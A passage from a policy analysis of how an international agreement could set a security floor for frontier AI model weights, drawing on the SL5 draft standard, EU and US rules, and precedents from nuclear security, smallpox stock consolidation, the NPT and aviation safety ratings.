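The chips need protections of their own. Under the draft, a chip would decrypt the weights only internally and keep them inaccessible to its host computer, even if an attacker controlled that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on the host's processor. Companies would also have to screen suppliers, inspect components for tampering, and hold all incoming data in a separate area until it has passed checks for hidden attacks on the models. According to the draft, however, nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks when the attacker is sophisticated.

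A floor for an international agreement would need a duty to tell the other parties about thefts, which this draft, written for individual companies, does not emphasise. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. IAPS recommends that companies and governments share information on incidents and near misses. This would be much harder between rival governments, because an honest report would reveal both a security weakness and the theft of a model.

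### Turning a standard into an obligation

Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which capabilities make a model subject to SL5, and the organisation's own security chief or site manager certifies the facility. This works for a company that wants the protection. But an agreement also has to bind companies that would rather not pay for that protection, so it can't let the holder of a model decide whether SL5 applies.

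Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply. The EU's AI Act already uses it, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But a compute threshold would miss a small model distilled from a stronger one, and would keep covering old models after open-weight models had overtaken them. Tests of dangerous capabilities address the concern more directly, but they are still immature, and a holder benefits from a low score. A reasonable compromise would be to cover every model above a compute threshold, add smaller ones that do well on capability tests, and exempt any model that is no better than one people can download. Whatever the trigger, the duty should apply to every copy, including those at cloud hosts.

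An agreement must also choose between prescribing controls and prescribing outcomes. RAND's levels describe an outcome (which attackers fail), while the SL5 draft mostly prescribes controls, such as two-person access and signed code. An inspector can confirm that a building has interlocking doors, but has no comparable way to confirm that it would withstand a billion-dollar operation lasting several years. But a list of controls goes out of date, and a holder can comply with every item while leaving some other route open. The limit on outgoing data has the advantages of both, because it is a measurable control with a calculable result. For example, an agreement could require that sending a model out through its normal connections take at least five years, and leave the engineering to the holder.

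Detailed controls would be even harder to agree on with China. The SL5 draft builds on a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on American intelligence directives, and it recommends encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency where companies can get them. Chinese laboratories are unlikely to trust those devices. IAPS wants Western data centres to stop depending on Chinese components. The United States and China could more easily agree on required results and each write their own list of controls, but they would then have to settle whether the two lists are equally strict.

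The floor also has to rise, since both the attackers and the models improve. MIRI's draft contains a procedure that might work for this. In an emergency, the agency's director could change certain limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is fast enough to ban software with a newly discovered flaw, but it doesn't help with shielded buildings or redesigned chips, which take years to produce.

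IAPS therefore suggests a standard that begins with current best practice and later advances to protection against the most sophisticated states. The SL5 Task Force's six-month activation could be part of such a schedule. Holders would build the parts that take longest now and activate the burdensome restrictions when models reached an agreed capability. The weakness is that the old defences would be protecting the most valuable model yet during those six months. An agreement could avoid this by requiring activation before a developer trains such a model, if the model's capability can be predicted.

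### Rules that already exist

The European Union has the most specific rules now in force. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, explains what this means for weights. Until they publish or securely delete the weights, signatories must track every stored copy, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and guard against theft by insiders. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, so the duty covers only weights that would give a thief something new.

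The code requires each company to state which attackers it intends to stop, but does not set a security level. The company must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. One company may therefore prepare for foreign intelligence services while another argues that it does not need to.

Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor of Illinois signed on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the Act will require large frontier developers to safeguard their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A state law can bind companies that do business in the state, but it cannot commit the United States to anything in a negotiation with China.

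The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. They will set a security floor for model weights only if "internal controls" includes protection against theft. If it does, the auditors could be the first outsiders to assess several frontier developers against one American standard.

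All of these rules impose duties on companies. They do not cover a defence ministry or intelligence agency that runs its own copy of a model, or any developer that operates only in China.

### What nuclear security shows

Governments faced a similar problem with plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A terrorist group that stole enough from one poorly guarded site could threaten any country, so every state had an interest in how the others guarded their material. Governments responded with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in 1987.

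The original convention set minimum levels of protection, but mainly for civilian material in international transport. A shipment of two kilograms or more of plutonium, for instance, must travel under constant surveillance by escorts who can quickly contact a response force. For material that stayed inside a country, the parties agreed to make theft a crime and to cooperate in recovering stolen material, but the convention set no minimum level of protection.

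In 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that extends the convention to civilian material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear facilities. It did not come into force until 2016, because two thirds of the parties had to ratify it first. States that have joined must set up a system of physical protection, pass laws for it and name an authority to enforce them. They must also apply twelve principles, such as basing protection on a current assessment of the threat and guarding the most dangerous material most heavily, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The amendment makes each state entirely responsible for its own system, and requires states to have one but lets them decide how strong it is.

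The details are in INFCIRC/225, a guidance document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It recommends nested security areas, round-the-clock guards and constant surveillance of the most sensitive rooms, for example by having people work in pairs. The IAEA has revised it five times, most recently in 2011, without having to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve the changes. An AI agreement could divide things the same way, with the duty in the treaty and the specifications in a document that experts can update.

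The IAEA's guidance, INFCIRC/225, is not binding in itself, but suppliers can make it so. The United States requires countries that receive American nuclear material to protect it adequately, and sends teams to check their sites against the guidance. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) that countries met the guidelines on about half of 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. It also found that US agencies had failed to visit some of the countries with the most dangerous material, or to return promptly to sites that had fallen short. The visits were not a random sample, so they do not give a reliable estimate of compliance worldwide, but half is still a poor result for material supplied on the condition that it be protected.

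The convention does not provide for routine inspections of physical protection. The IAEA's regular inspectors check whether a state has diverted material to weapons, not how well it protects the material from theft. The agency sends advisory missions on physical protection only when a state invites them. The convention also excludes material in military use, which is most of the world's weapons-usable stock. An AI agreement with the same exemption would exclude any copies the armed forces hold. Scholefield and colleagues would prefer their treaty to cover military models, though no nuclear power has accepted the equivalent for its warheads.

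If only half the sites meet a security standard, that may be tolerable for plutonium, since a thief gets only the amount taken and guards can recover it, but it would be much worse for model weights.

### Do negotiated floors sink?

The convention's qualified language illustrates the main objection to a common floor. If every party must consent, and party i will accept a standard no stricter than aᵢ, the agreed floor is

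F = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

The negotiation is then also a weakest-link game, because the least willing party decides for everyone. The same can happen among companies and regulators, as it did with the EU code. A draft from March 2025 set a minimum of SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text from July lets signatories define their own goal.

A low floor could do harm. Companies that now exceed it might relax their security once they are certified, and parties might share models more freely with holders they wrongly believe to be safe. Using the earlier figures, if a floor cut one holder's risk from 30 to 20 percent but the risk for each of the three best holders rose from 2 to 7 percent, the total risk would rise from 37.4 to 38.9 percent.

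Still, a low floor is often better than none. If the same floor moved the worst holder to 20 percent and the others stayed where they were, the total would fall to 28.5 percent. Some parties refuse a strict standard because they can't afford it, and money or engineers from the others may change their minds.

The formula assumes that every party is entitled to hold frontier weights. An agreement can instead require parties to meet the floor before receiving them. A state that rejected the standard could still join, accept the limits on training and use models that run in someone else's data centre. No developer could place a copy of the weights on its territory, so its refusal would not lower the floor for the other parties. MIRI's draft already treats chips this way, since only parties may own large clusters and they must accept monitoring in return. American nuclear suppliers also attach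 conditions to what they supply, although their record shows that such conditions need follow-up after delivery.

The threat to withhold model weights works only on states that do not yet have them. The United States and China both have frontier developers, so neither can threaten to withhold a model that the other has already trained. Between them, the floor can be no higher than the strictest standard both will accept, and each would have to apply it to laboratories that the other considers its most important intelligence targets.

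## The case for helping weaker parties reach the floor

Some holders will lack the money or skill to reach a common floor. If a theft from any holder hurts everyone, a strong party may gain more from spending a dollar on a weak holder's defences than on its own.

Helping the weakest holder clearly reduces risk the most when a thief makes one attempt on the easiest target, since improvements anywhere else change nothing. This can also be true when the thief tries everyone. The five holders in the earlier example have yearly risks of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent. If halving any holder's risk costs the same, halving one of the 2 percent risks lowers the chance of at least one theft from 37.4 to 36.8 percent. Spending the same money on the weakest holder lowers it to 24.0 percent, a reduction about twenty times as large.

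### When a gift pays for the giver

Economists have studied when a selfish country would pay for another country's share of a weakest-link good. Vicary wrote in 1990 that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". In *Weakest-link public goods*, Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared gifts of money with gifts in kind, where the donor provides the protection directly.

Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, give a simple version of the game. Two countries differ only in wealth. Each country's satisfaction is proportional to c¹⁻ᵃ × Gᵃ, where c is its private spending and G is the shared protection, equal to the lower of the two countries' protection levels. A country acting alone would spend a fraction a of its wealth on protection. The countries first decide how much to give each other, and then each divides what it then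 has between protection and private spending.

Suppose the countries have 80 and 20, and a is one half. Without a gift, the poor country spends 10 on protection. The rich country also spends 10, because anything above that would be wasted, and keeps 70. If it gives away 13.3, the poor country has 33.3 and spends half of that, or 16.7, on protection. The rich country matches this and keeps 50. The gift therefore raises the rich country's own satisfaction from √(70 × 10) = 26.5 to √(50 × 16.7) = 28.9.

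A gift of money is worthwhile only if the poorer country has less than a/(1 + a) of the combined wealth, which is one third in this example because a is one half. No country spends half its wealth on protecting computer files, and when a is small the two kinds of gift have very different effects. The table applies the same equations to other cases.

| Share of wealth each would spend on protection | Wealth of the two countries | Protection without a gift | With the rich country's best gift of money | With its best gift in kind |
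|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 and 40 | 20 | 20 (no gift) | 20 (no gift) |
| 50% | 80 and 20 | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 90 and 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 90 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 (no gift) | 0.45 |

In the last row, the poor country would spend only one cent of each donated dollar on protection, so the rich country gives no money. Equipment is worth giving because all of it goes into protection. The rich country pays 0.45 for the poor country's defences and 0.45 for its own, and is still better off. With these preferences, giving equipment benefits the rich country as long as the poorer country has less than about 19 percent of the combined wealth.

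Vicary and Sandler found that giving money can leave both countries better off than giving in kind if the countries are equally efficient at producing protection. In AI security, the donor will often be more efficient, because a leading developer's engineers have experience that a small cloud company can't quickly buy. This is another reason to give help in kind rather than money.

The result also assumes that the two countries settle on the best outcome available to them, which people don't always manage. Lei and colleagues tested the game on 140 students in New Zealand, mostly in fixed pairs that played 30 rounds. They chose the payments so that gifts of money and gifts in kind should have worked equally well. Players generally produced less protection than predicted. Gifts in kind led to more protection than money when one player started with 8.25 and the other with 1.75, but money did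 better when they started with 6.25 and 3.75. When the rich players could choose, they preferred gifts in kind in both situations, though this was not always in their interest.

The theory fits small states, cloud hosts and contractors better than the two main powers, China and the United States. China has far more than 19 percent of their combined wealth, so neither would pay for the other's security on these grounds. The case for help between them has to rest on sharing knowledge, which costs the giver little money but may reveal a good deal.

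### What help would reveal

*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, includes most of the obvious kinds of help. It describes a government helping AI companies, but between rivals, each kind of help would also pass information in both directions. The table orders the kinds of help roughly from least to most revealing, though the order is a matter of judgement.

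| Kind of help | What the recipient learns about the helper | What the helper learns about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance and plans for responding to incidents | Nothing that others can't read | Nothing |
| Staff vetting methods | What screeners look for, which helps a spy prepare | Little, if the recipient does its own vetting |
| Secure buildings, equipment and guard training | How the helper protects similar sites | Where the sites are and how they are laid out |
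| Secure chips and tamper-resistant modules for weights | The design, which engineers can take apart | What hardware the recipient depends on |
| AI tools that find software flaws | Part of the helper's hacking ability | The recipient's code, if the helper runs the tool |
| Threat intelligence | Which attackers the helper is watching, and perhaps how | Which warnings the recipient acts on |
| Tests by outside attackers | The helper's methods of attack | The recipient's actual weaknesses |

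The most revealing help is often the most useful. A fence can't protect against a flaw in the software that controls the weights, but a skilled team of testers might find the flaw in a week. AI tools could do some of this work, but attackers could use the same tools to find flaws. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cybersecurity abilities of frontier models. If a government gave a rival such a model to protect the rival's laboratories, the rival could also use it for hacking.

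### Sharing the idea of a lock

Nuclear powers have faced the same problem with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. A user has to enter a code before the weapon will arm, and most of the locks disable themselves after too many wrong attempts.

The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of the idea. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) points out that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War, and the speech is one example. It took almost no effort, and the Soviet government didn't have to show anyone its weapons, though this also meant that the United States could not check what the Soviets had done with the idea. Later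 crises could not undo the help, because it did not depend on continued cooperation.

Sharing the technology itself proved harder than sharing the idea. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to give the technology to China, fearing that it would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked. The article also describes a compromise that American scientists had used with France since the early 1970s to get around legal limits. French scientists explained their approach to a warhead problem, and the Americans told them only whether they were on the right track. This method, sometimes called "20 questions", could also work for AI security. A laboratory could describe a planned defence and ask whether it has a serious hole, without learning how the other side would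 exploit it, but it would have to reveal the plan to a possible attacker.

### Nunn-Lugar

The largest programme of security assistance between former enemies began in November 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow, the US Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. By January 2014 the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 nuclear warheads and eliminate 33 submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). Promises of assistance also helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

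Much of the security work was simple. American teams first installed hardened doors, locks and fences, and later added alarms and systems for tracking inventory. Congress provided about $840 million for the Pentagon's work on warhead storage between 1995 and 2011. The Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency spent more than $1 billion to protect nuclear material at dozens of other Russian sites, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020).

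Russia accepted the equipment more readily than the visitors. For years it would not say how many warhead sites needed work, or let Americans in to plan it. GAO (2003) blamed this for slow progress and saw little reason to expect a change. This proved too pessimistic about the warhead sites, where Russia granted some access in 2003. The two presidents agreed in 2005 to speed up the work, and American agencies finished the planned upgrades there by the end of 2008. But Russia never opened major facilities in three closed cities that had produced material for weapons. American agencies could also overstate the results. GAO found in 2007 that the Department of Energy counted a building as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even when it planned further work there.

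The agreement behind the Pentagon's programme lapsed in June 2013. By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials reportedly objected to giving Americans extensive access without getting the same. In December 2014, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States had imposed sanctions, Moscow refused further American help protecting its largest stocks of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium (Bender, *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance*, 2015). In October 2016 it also ended joint work on converting research reactors (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016).

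The fences and cameras at the Russian sites stayed in place after Americans stopped visiting. Experts who spoke to GAO for its 2020 report thought the sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders, but were unlikely to be guarding adequately against theft by their own staff. Without visits, US officials could not check this. AI security would probably suffer more if a helper withdrew. A fence lasts for decades, but a data centre's software needs constant repairs, so the defences left behind would soon go out of date.

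### Pakistan and Resolution 1540

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. By November 2007 it had spent almost $100 million, according to Sanger and Broad. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and the training of Pakistani staff in the United States. It also went towards a training centre in Pakistan, which was supposed to open that year but was far from finished.

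Pakistan was often reluctant to show how or where it used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal the locations of its weapons or how much new bomb fuel it was producing. A former official who had worked on the programme told the reporters that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistani officers suspected that the real purpose of the aid was to learn how to find and disable the arsenal. Washington withheld its weapon locks, partly for legal reasons, and the Pakistanis feared that any American device might contain a hidden kill switch. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that the arsenal was safe under the conditions at the time.

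Relations worsened sharply in 2011, when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without warning its government. The programme's secrecy makes it hard to trace what happened to the security aid. Some related work continued. In 2015, the Congressional Research Service listed Pakistan among the priorities of a State Department programme for engaging weapons scientists.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also invites better-equipped states to help those that lack the means. A committee passes requests for help to possible donors but does not pay for projects itself.

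Much of the money for this kind of work has come through the Global Partnership, which the G8 countries founded in 2002. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, and the other members together pledged up to the same amount. The Partnership had provided $21 billion by 2015, but this figure does not measure what Resolution 1540 achieved, because the Partnership initially concentrated on Russia. The results of training officials and improving laws are also harder to count than dismantled missiles. The State Department tried to measure such results with a 419-point survey of countries' export controls.

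States write their own requests and reports under the resolution, so they decide how much to disclose. This makes the arrangement shallower than Nunn-Lugar, but less dependent on one relationship. When the other G8 members suspended Russia in 2014, the Global Partnership carried on with projects elsewhere. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate for ten years.

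### Could help make matters worse?

The fear that kept American weapon locks out of China also applies to AI. A government that knows how a rival's data centres detect intruders can plan a theft around those methods. If both sides use the same product, each can also search its own copy for flaws that exist in the other's.

The risk that security help could aid a theft is a weak reason to withhold general advice. A sound defence should still work when an attacker knows its design, and anyone can already read the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. The risk is a much better reason to withhold flaw-finding tools and details of attack methods, which a recipient could use in a theft immediately.

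Help may also reward neglect. In the last row of the table of gifts, the poor country spent 0.10 on its own protection before the gift in kind and nothing after it. A donor could require the recipient to keep paying its 0.10, and would then need to give only 0.35 to reach the same level. The poor country would still be better off than without help. But the recipient may doubt that the donor would withhold the gift, since a theft would hurt the donor too. A condition is more credible if the penalty is the loss of something else, such as access to chips or to new models. The donor can also agree in advance that the recipient will later take over the costs. The United States was gradually passing responsibility for the security systems at nuclear material sites to Russia and planned to continue its support until January 2018, but Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in December 2014.

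The conflict with espionage is harder to resolve. American and Chinese intelligence agencies presumably want to see inside AI laboratories in each other's countries. When one country helps the other fix a security weakness, its own spies can no longer use that weakness, including to look for violations of the agreement. The recipient has a similar worry, as Pakistan's suspicions show, because an engineer who inspects a laboratory to improve its security learns what a spy would want to know.

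If the United States leaves a weakness in a Chinese laboratory's security open, it cannot reserve that weakness for its own spies. Other states may get in too, and they could use the stolen model against the United States. Governments already face this choice when they discover a flaw in widely used software and must either tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. The argument for closing the weakness would be stronger under an agreement that made theft the main danger. Even so, the United States and China are unlikely to test each other's defences or exchange their best threat intelligence. Published guidance, vetting methods and designs for secure buildings are more realistic forms of help.

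### Assistance in current AI proposals

Recent proposals mostly call for governments to help their own companies with security. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified warnings with AI developers and invest in protections that companies can't justify commercially. One of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations to American policymakers in 2026 is for the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others to write guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. That recommendation appears among the measures for extending the American lead over foreign competitors.

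Two of the 23 recommendations involve other countries. Under one, the United States would use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Under the other, countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines and on verification technology. Neither includes help with protecting model weights. Among allies, such help would be easiest to justify in countries that host an American developer's models, because the helper would be protecting American weights and would already know much of what a security inspection reveals.

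The SL5 draft is the closest thing rivals have to McNaughton's speech. A Chinese laboratory can read it without asking for help or admitting a weakness, but would have to find substitutes for the American encryption devices the draft recommends.

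## The case for limiting who may hold frontier weights

Some holders will stay insecure whatever help they get. Shielded buildings take years to construct, a government may refuse to let foreign engineers see its sites, and no equipment protects a model from officials who work for a foreign spy agency. The only sure way to prevent theft from such a holder is never to let it have a copy.

Even careful holders add risk, which is why cutting the earlier group from ten to three helped so much. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, reasoned similarly in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It held that exporting advanced models to any country raises the risk of theft, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with robust export controls. A reliable government may also fall in a coup, and its successor would inherit the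 weights. Because an agreement can't take back a copy once a state has it, parties that are unsure about a state have a reason to wait.

### Refusal, remote access and merger

Parties can limit who holds frontier weights by preventing new copies or removing existing ones. To prevent new copies, they can refuse a state membership, in which case the state gets no weights and usually no AI chips, but has no obligations to them. They can also admit a state on the condition that it uses frontier models only remotely, by sending requests to a data centre elsewhere. To remove existing copies, they can merge current holders into fewer sites.

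Remote access gives a state most of what it would want from a model, but users depend on a foreign supplier that can cut them off and may be able to read their requests. Users could also still distil the model. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress recommends that the US government's scheme for promoting American AI abroad cover cloud services that Americans operate. For partners worried about sovereignty, it recommends data centres in their own countries with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. This may reassure a partner, but if the model also runs in those data centres, there is a copy of the weights on the partner's soil.

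In a merger, several companies can share a heavily guarded site and still control their own models. A break-in might then expose more than one model, but if the models are equally capable, losing three is not much worse than losing one. If ten separate holders each face a 5 percent yearly risk of a break-in, three shared sites would be safer as long as the yearly risk at each stayed below about 16 percent.

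### What the proposals offer outsiders

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is harsher on non-parties than the other proposals. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An international agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to everyone else. Exports of other advanced chips to non-parties would also need the agency's authorisation. If there were credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI hardware.

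The draft's requirement to move chip clusters into declared facilities would also merge sites. Parties would have 120 days to comply, and the rule would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the agency could order further mergers. But these rules apply only to chips, so a party could keep copies of its weights on any number of drives. A cluster of 16 H100s would also be exempt, and its 1,280 gigabytes of memory would be enough to run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 for a modest number of users.

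The fuller agreement by Scher and colleagues relies more on persuasion. It offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if these incentives fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in one joint project, which would combine several holders into one at the training stage.

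Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, use of the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs produce. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as something like observers who barely vote, and their membership as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a more important role for some of them in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and that more companies and countries would be able to catch up with the frontier. Plan A therefore restricts where models run but deliberately increases the number of developers.

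### The US diffusion rule

The United States adopted such a rule, the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but never enforced it. The rule created the first American export category for model weights. It covered closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less capable than the best open one.

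Exporters of covered weights generally needed a licence. According to the bureau's summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights without one to any country not under a US arms embargo. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. A leading American developer that met them could still have placed its best model in dozens of countries, so the rule limited who could control the weights more than the number of copies.

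The rule was stricter about chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. The closest allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, a large middle group faced caps, and countries under an arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. Companies in the middle group could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards. Companies with a worldwide licence to build data centres had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country.

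Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The withdrawal also removed the export category for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

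The replacement controls chips. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that meets certain conditions. These rules cover rented chips, which customers can use to train their own models, rather than the use of somebody else's finished model.

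Other American policies may increase the number of places that hold frontier weights. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to build large AI facilities with Gulf money and American technology. If American developers run their best models there, each site will need a copy of the weights.

### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

Smallpox is the best-known case of reducing the number of holders of something dangerous. Like weights, the virus can be copied, because a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. A leak from any laboratory could have restarted the spread of the disease. In the mid-1970s, as the campaign to eradicate smallpox neared its end, about 75 laboratories reported that they had the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few approved centres. By 1978, fewer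 than 20 laboratories still had any.

One of these was Henry Bedson's laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. WHO had turned down its application to become an approved centre, partly over safety concerns, and its smallpox work was due to end that year. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above the laboratory, fell ill with smallpox. She died on September 11. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Bedson died by suicide while Parker was in hospital. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, probably through a service duct, but a court later cleared the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established the route for certain.

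The Birmingham laboratory caused a death months before it was due to stop. A merger reduces the risk only when the weaker sites have given up their copies, and a site that expects to close has little reason to pay for better protection in the meantime.

After Parker's death, governments were more willing to give up the virus. By 1981, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa still had official stocks, and by 1984 Britain and South Africa had destroyed theirs or sent them elsewhere. The two remaining collections are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Siberian institute that received the Russian collection from Moscow in 1994.

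WHO's experts recommended in 1986 that both countries destroy their remaining stocks of the virus. Its member states later set a deadline of June 1999 but have postponed destruction several times. Scientists who want to keep the virus say they need it to test vaccines and drugs. Many developing countries have favoured destruction because an escaped virus could reach them too.

The merger also left some risks in place. WHO mostly had to take countries' word that they had destroyed their samples. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. The Soviet Union, one of the two official custodians, may have been the most dangerous holder of all. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that it had produced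 smallpox by the tonne as a weapon. Limiting who holds a sample also does little once others can make one, and in 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000.

Consolidating frontier models would be harder in one respect than consolidating smallpox stocks was. Most laboratories had no further use for the virus after the disease was eradicated, whereas a frontier model earns money every day. Its owner would be more likely to accept a move to a shared site, where the model could keep running, than an order to delete it.

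### States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, and the annotations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but today there are nine.

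Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Pakistan developed nuclear weapons partly through theft. In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to produce material for bombs, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Poor security at one contractor therefore helped a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty become a supplier to others.

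Exclusion did not always last. Countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's nuclear test. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction after India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, even though India kept its weapons. A government deciding whether to stay out of an AI agreement could conclude that the parties will eventually offer it better terms. South Africa is a more hopeful example. It built six weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

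The NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Making a state like North Korea comply would be difficult. Even a cooperative state could not prove that it had deleted every copy of its weights.

### Aviation safety ratings

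Restricted access has worked better as an incentive in aviation. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell those airlines' flights as their own.

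The FAA downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014. India hired more inspectors and regained the higher rating in April 2015. Mexico lost the higher rating in May 2021, changed its aviation law and recovered the rating in September 2023, with technical help from the FAA. Thailand needed almost ten years, and Bangladesh, downgraded in 2009, still had the lower rating fifteen years later. Governments clearly cared about the rating, though these examples do not show how quickly the regulators would have improved without the pressure.

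An AI agreement could copy several features of the aviation system. The standard is public, any country can meet it, and a country that does so regains its access. The restriction also takes effect without the consent of the restricted country's government. By contrast, a country that had not tested a bomb before 1967 can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Requiring certification for chip imports would be closer to the aviation model, as was the diffusion rule's offer of more chips to companies that met its standards.

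Denying a state access to frontier weights gives less leverage than barring an airline from New York, because the state may be able to train or steal a model, while the airline can't replace the destination. The threat of exclusion is therefore most useful against states that could neither train nor steal one.

### When exclusion raises the total risk

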